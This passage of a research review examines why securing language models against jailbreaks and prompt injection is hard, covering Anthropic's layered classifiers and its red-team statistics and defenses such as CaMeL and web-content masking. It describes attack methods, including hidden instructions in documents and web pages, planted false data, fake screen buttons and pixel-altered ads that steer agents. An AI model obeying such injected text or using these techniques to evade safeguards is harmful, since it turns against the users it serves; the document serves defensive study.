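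The answer is most persuasive for false advice and rigged shopping recommendations, where the victim must not notice anything. It is less persuasive for content filters, because someone who wants forbidden pictures can often find an image generator without a filter. Tramèr also complained in 2021 that attacks didn't seem to happen outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues show that attacks would work on products that millions of people use, but they report no case of anyone using them to deceive the public, and they describe real-world attacks as a future possibility.

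## Tramèr's case that language models make progress harder, and the objections

Nasr and colleagues had to check their successful attacks by hand, and they couldn't rank the twelve defenses because the benchmarks counted success differently. In their position paper, Rando and colleagues argue that such difficulties are inherent in studying language models, whose security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. They examine six research areas, and jailbreaks illustrate the argument best.

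### No formal meaning of "harmful"

The image problem fits on one line. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the worst an attacker can do to a model f at an input x as

δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x′) ), taken over all x′ in C(x)

Here C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For an image classifier, C(x) contains every picture within ε of x, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

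Neither part applies to a chatbot. No formula can determine whether an answer is harmful. Early jailbreak studies searched the answer for set phrases. Most researchers now ask another language model to judge, which Rando and colleagues consider circular, because the judge has to apply a concept that nobody has defined. People also struggle to judge answers, since a non-expert can't tell whether instructions for a weapon would work.

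C(x) has no natural limit either. For images, the bound ensures that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, since an attacker who replaces the cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. But a developer may want a language model never to explain how to make a nerve agent, no matter what the user types, so any text may be an attack. Some of these attacks are trivial, as when a user supplies the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. An attacker with a copy of the model may also retrain it. Nobody would allow retraining in the image game, because the attacker could just train the classifier to be wrong.

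Other areas have become vaguer in the same way. "Unlearning" used to mean removing the influence of one training example, and there are exact methods for doing that. For language models it often means removing a whole topic, such as bioweapons, while leaving the model's other knowledge of biology intact.

The argument fits prompt injection less well. Rando and colleagues concede that the attacker's goal there is often clear, such as sending an email the user didn't ask for, and that a program can check whether that happened. Only the range of possible attacks remains unlimited.

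### No clear target and no principled defense

An attacker who wants a wrong label from a classifier can follow the gradient of the loss, but jailbreaks have no such loss. Researchers instead use a substitute, such as the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe even this search as close to random, so the best attacks have often come from people.

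This also hurts defenders. Adversarial training works on images because a program can find a near-worst attack at every training step. Without such a program, developers mostly train on attacks they already know. Certified defenses are even further out of reach, because a proof about every input in C(x) requires defining what C(x) contains and what counts as failure. According to the paper, there is "little hope" of building defenses on principled foundations.

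Automated attacks have improved since the paper first appeared. According to MCML, a machine-learning center in Munich, an attack from June 2026 considerably outperforms earlier methods, even against a specially trained model with a detector added. The claim that people find the best attacks may soon be outdated, but better attacks don't provide the foundations that a defense still lacks.

### Fallible judges and changing models

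Some AI judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defense whose output filter resembles the judge may get a near-perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers.

Usefulness is just as hard to measure. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe, so an evaluator also has to check how much less useful the defense makes the model for ordinary users. For an image classifier, the evaluator can measure accuracy on the test images again, but no comparable test set covers everything people use a chatbot for.

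Companies also change their models without announcing it. If last month's jailbreak no longer works, the company may have made the model more robust, added a filter or blocked that one attack, and outsiders can't go back to the old version to find out which. The dispute over Ensemble Everything Everywhere ended differently because researchers on both sides could rerun the attack.

### Real problems and simple refusals

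Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view. One is that the field only looks stuck because it has moved from a toy problem to real ones. Researchers could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking, such as one where the attacker can add only a fixed number of words, but they mostly chose to study unrestricted attackers.

There is now more reason to think those attackers exist. The program of a June 2026 conference, published by the Stanford Security Lab (2026), lists talks from Palo Alto Networks and the German research center CISPA about prompt injections found in the wild. This justifies studying the messy problem, but it doesn't address the position paper's complaint that progress on that problem is hard to measure.

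Another objection is that refusing should be easier than classifying. A classifier must recognize guacamole and never confuse it with a cat, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that there are many ways to express the same knowledge, and that a user can break a forbidden question into harmless ones.

Schwinn and colleagues, who mostly share the pessimism, note that a filter can look for harmful content in a chatbot's answer without recognizing the attack that produced it. This strengthens the objection, because a classifier's label, such as "guacamole", gives a defender no sign of an attack.

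### Anthropic's layered safeguards

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best evidence for this approach, and for the further objection that layers of imperfect safeguards may be enough. These separate models screen a chatbot's conversations and are trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. Human testers looked for a single method, or jailbreak, that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

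| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 4, after 27 hours of work on average |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | None with full detail in the contest |

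The final version adds a probe, a check of the chatbot's internal signals that takes little compute. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 original. Stopping so many skilled attempts while hardly bothering ordinary users is a better result than a reader would expect from the position paper's title.

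The numbers are less decisive than they look. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could be luck. The claim about the final version covers only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, so a jailbreak that gets half the detail could still exist. Language models graded the answers, and they can misgrade. The contest produced no full jailbreak of the two-filter version in the last row, but experts working outside it found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

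The safeguards also make successful attacks less useful, because evading them can make the model's answers much worse. Two attacks of a kind that could evade the oldest version of the safeguards lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but they worry that such systems are too complex and secret for outsiders to test properly. Anthropic has published a good deal about its system's design, but everyone who wrote the classifier paper works there, and Rando and Carlini now do too.

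### Does a higher cost to attackers count as security?

The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. Recent tests support this for old attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of AgentDojo's original attacks never succeeded against a recent model, even with no defense added, but newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time.

Rando and colleagues respond that this is progress in the average case, not in the worst case. The distinction is sound, but it can make any imperfect defense look worthless. People rate safes by how many minutes they hold out against a skilled burglar with tools. If breaking a model's defenses took a hundred hours of expert work, that would deter most people who want help with a weapon, and the company might notice them before they finished.

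The comparison with safes fails after the first success, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while anyone who gets a copy of a jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it. AI agents are also lowering the cost of the labor needed to find one. Making jailbreaks more expensive to find therefore protects against amateurs but doesn't reliably stop a well-funded group. Raising the cost of an attack offers less protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can plant the same text on a thousand web pages for almost nothing.

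### Benchmark chasing

Schwinn and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis independently in February 2025, but they put more of the blame on researchers, arguing that the field made little progress because people tried to improve benchmark numbers without testing their defenses rigorously. The image research suggests that better habits alone wouldn't solve the problem, since careful testing exposed the false claims but didn't produce a classifier that withstands attack.

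They propose studying narrower questions on models that anyone can download. For example, engineers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden input. The evaluator then knows that a successful attack exists, so a search that finds nothing must have missed it.

Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that outsiders would break many language-model defenses, as they had with image defenses, because the work would cost too much. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve that October, but this took a large team and a contest with prize money, so the worry about cost still seems reasonable.

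### What Tramèr and his co-authors propose

Rando and colleagues make a similar recommendation. They want researchers to state whether each paper is meant to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and they want reviewers to judge it by that aim. An attack on a product can be worth publishing even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. Scientific work should concentrate on well-defined sub-problems, as the work on bounded image changes did.

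That precedent isn't encouraging, since the image problem was well defined and remains unsolved. The paper responds that a precise problem at least lets researchers measure their progress, and that if they can't solve precise problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

Tramèr has also taken a more practical approach, in which he assumes that the model will remain unreliable and builds the security around it. On his Future of Life Institute page, he asks about "security boundaries", meaning whether engineers can build systems that have certain capabilities but cannot access others. He also asks whether using one AI system to keep another in check would just "kick the can down the road". CaMeL, which he and his collaborators released in March 2025, uses ordinary program code for the crucial checks.

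### How CaMeL works

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the client named in them. One language model, the planner, reads only this request. The planner writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. The program fetches the minutes, finds the client's address in them, and sends the minutes to that address. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.

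When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model with no tools reads it. This model can only return a value, here an address, which the interpreter stores under a name. The planner never receives the minutes, so instructions hidden in them can't add a step to the plan, such as deleting the user's files.

Hidden text could still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, a small piece of code that checks these records and allows or blocks the call. A policy might block a call that would send the minutes to anyone who isn't already allowed to read them.

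Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a whole group of recent systems that likewise enforce fixed rules outside the model. CaMeL gives strong protection, but later tests suggest that it costs a lot of usefulness:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system that the paper introduces completed 59 and let four attacks through.
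- On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, 2.5% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% through and completed 90%, but every defense faced the same attacks, and such tests flatter filters.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier called CaMeL's task performance "comparable" to that of an undefended assistant. Preparation may explain part of the difference. The planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must first document each tool's output format, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out.

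CaMeL's policies are the other drawback. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with them, it blocked every attack but became much less useful. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. These succeeded 49% of the time with no defense, 25% against CaMeL without policies, and 23% against CaMeL with its normal policies. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences between values, stopped them all. But writing complete policies for real work is much harder than writing them for a benchmark.

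### Masking untrusted web content

CaMeL's planner can plan without seeing untrusted content because AgentDojo offers a fixed set of tools with clear purposes. A web agent has to look at the page, where an attacker's comment may appear beside the site's own buttons. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, with Tramèr as last author, propose hiding the risky parts of the page in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (NeurIPS 2026). A page's code usually shows which parts contain reviews, comments or advertisements, and their system replaces these with labeled blanks before the agent sees the page.

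If the agent needs something from a blank, it asks a separate model, which may answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a short list. These answers cannot contain an injected instruction. On ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks as before, and their typical cost was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. On GitLab, a site where programmers share code, a few tasks required free text, such as a contributor's name, so the system asked the user to approve the text first.

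In a test on GitLab, no attack succeeded against the defended agent, while 17% succeeded against the undefended one. Nikolić and colleagues had strengthened these attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. However, the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and site owners don't plant attacks themselves. When the team deliberately mislabeled the one element that held the attack, 6% of attacks succeeded. When a language model labeled the pages, it missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit but 8.5% of them on GitLab.

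### What these designs leave unprotected

Both designs prevent an attacker from giving the agent new instructions, but the model that reads untrusted content can still be wrong. With masking, an attacker might get that model to confirm the wrong project as the one the user meant, and the agent would then invite a colleague to it. Checking more values or asking the user more often would reduce this risk but make the assistant slower and less independent.

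The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which Tramèr also co-wrote, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might appear. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with the four it needed on AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker could still use a fake button to steer it down a harmful branch of its own plan. CaMeL's policies help little here, because a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to check.

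In one attack, Foerster and colleagues used gradients to alter the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen misreported what was there. This is the old problem of adversarial images, now in a system designed to tolerate an unreliable model.

The separation also fails for some requests. If a user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, the file's author decides what the agent does. None of these designs stops jailbreaks, because they protect the user's request from other people, and in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.
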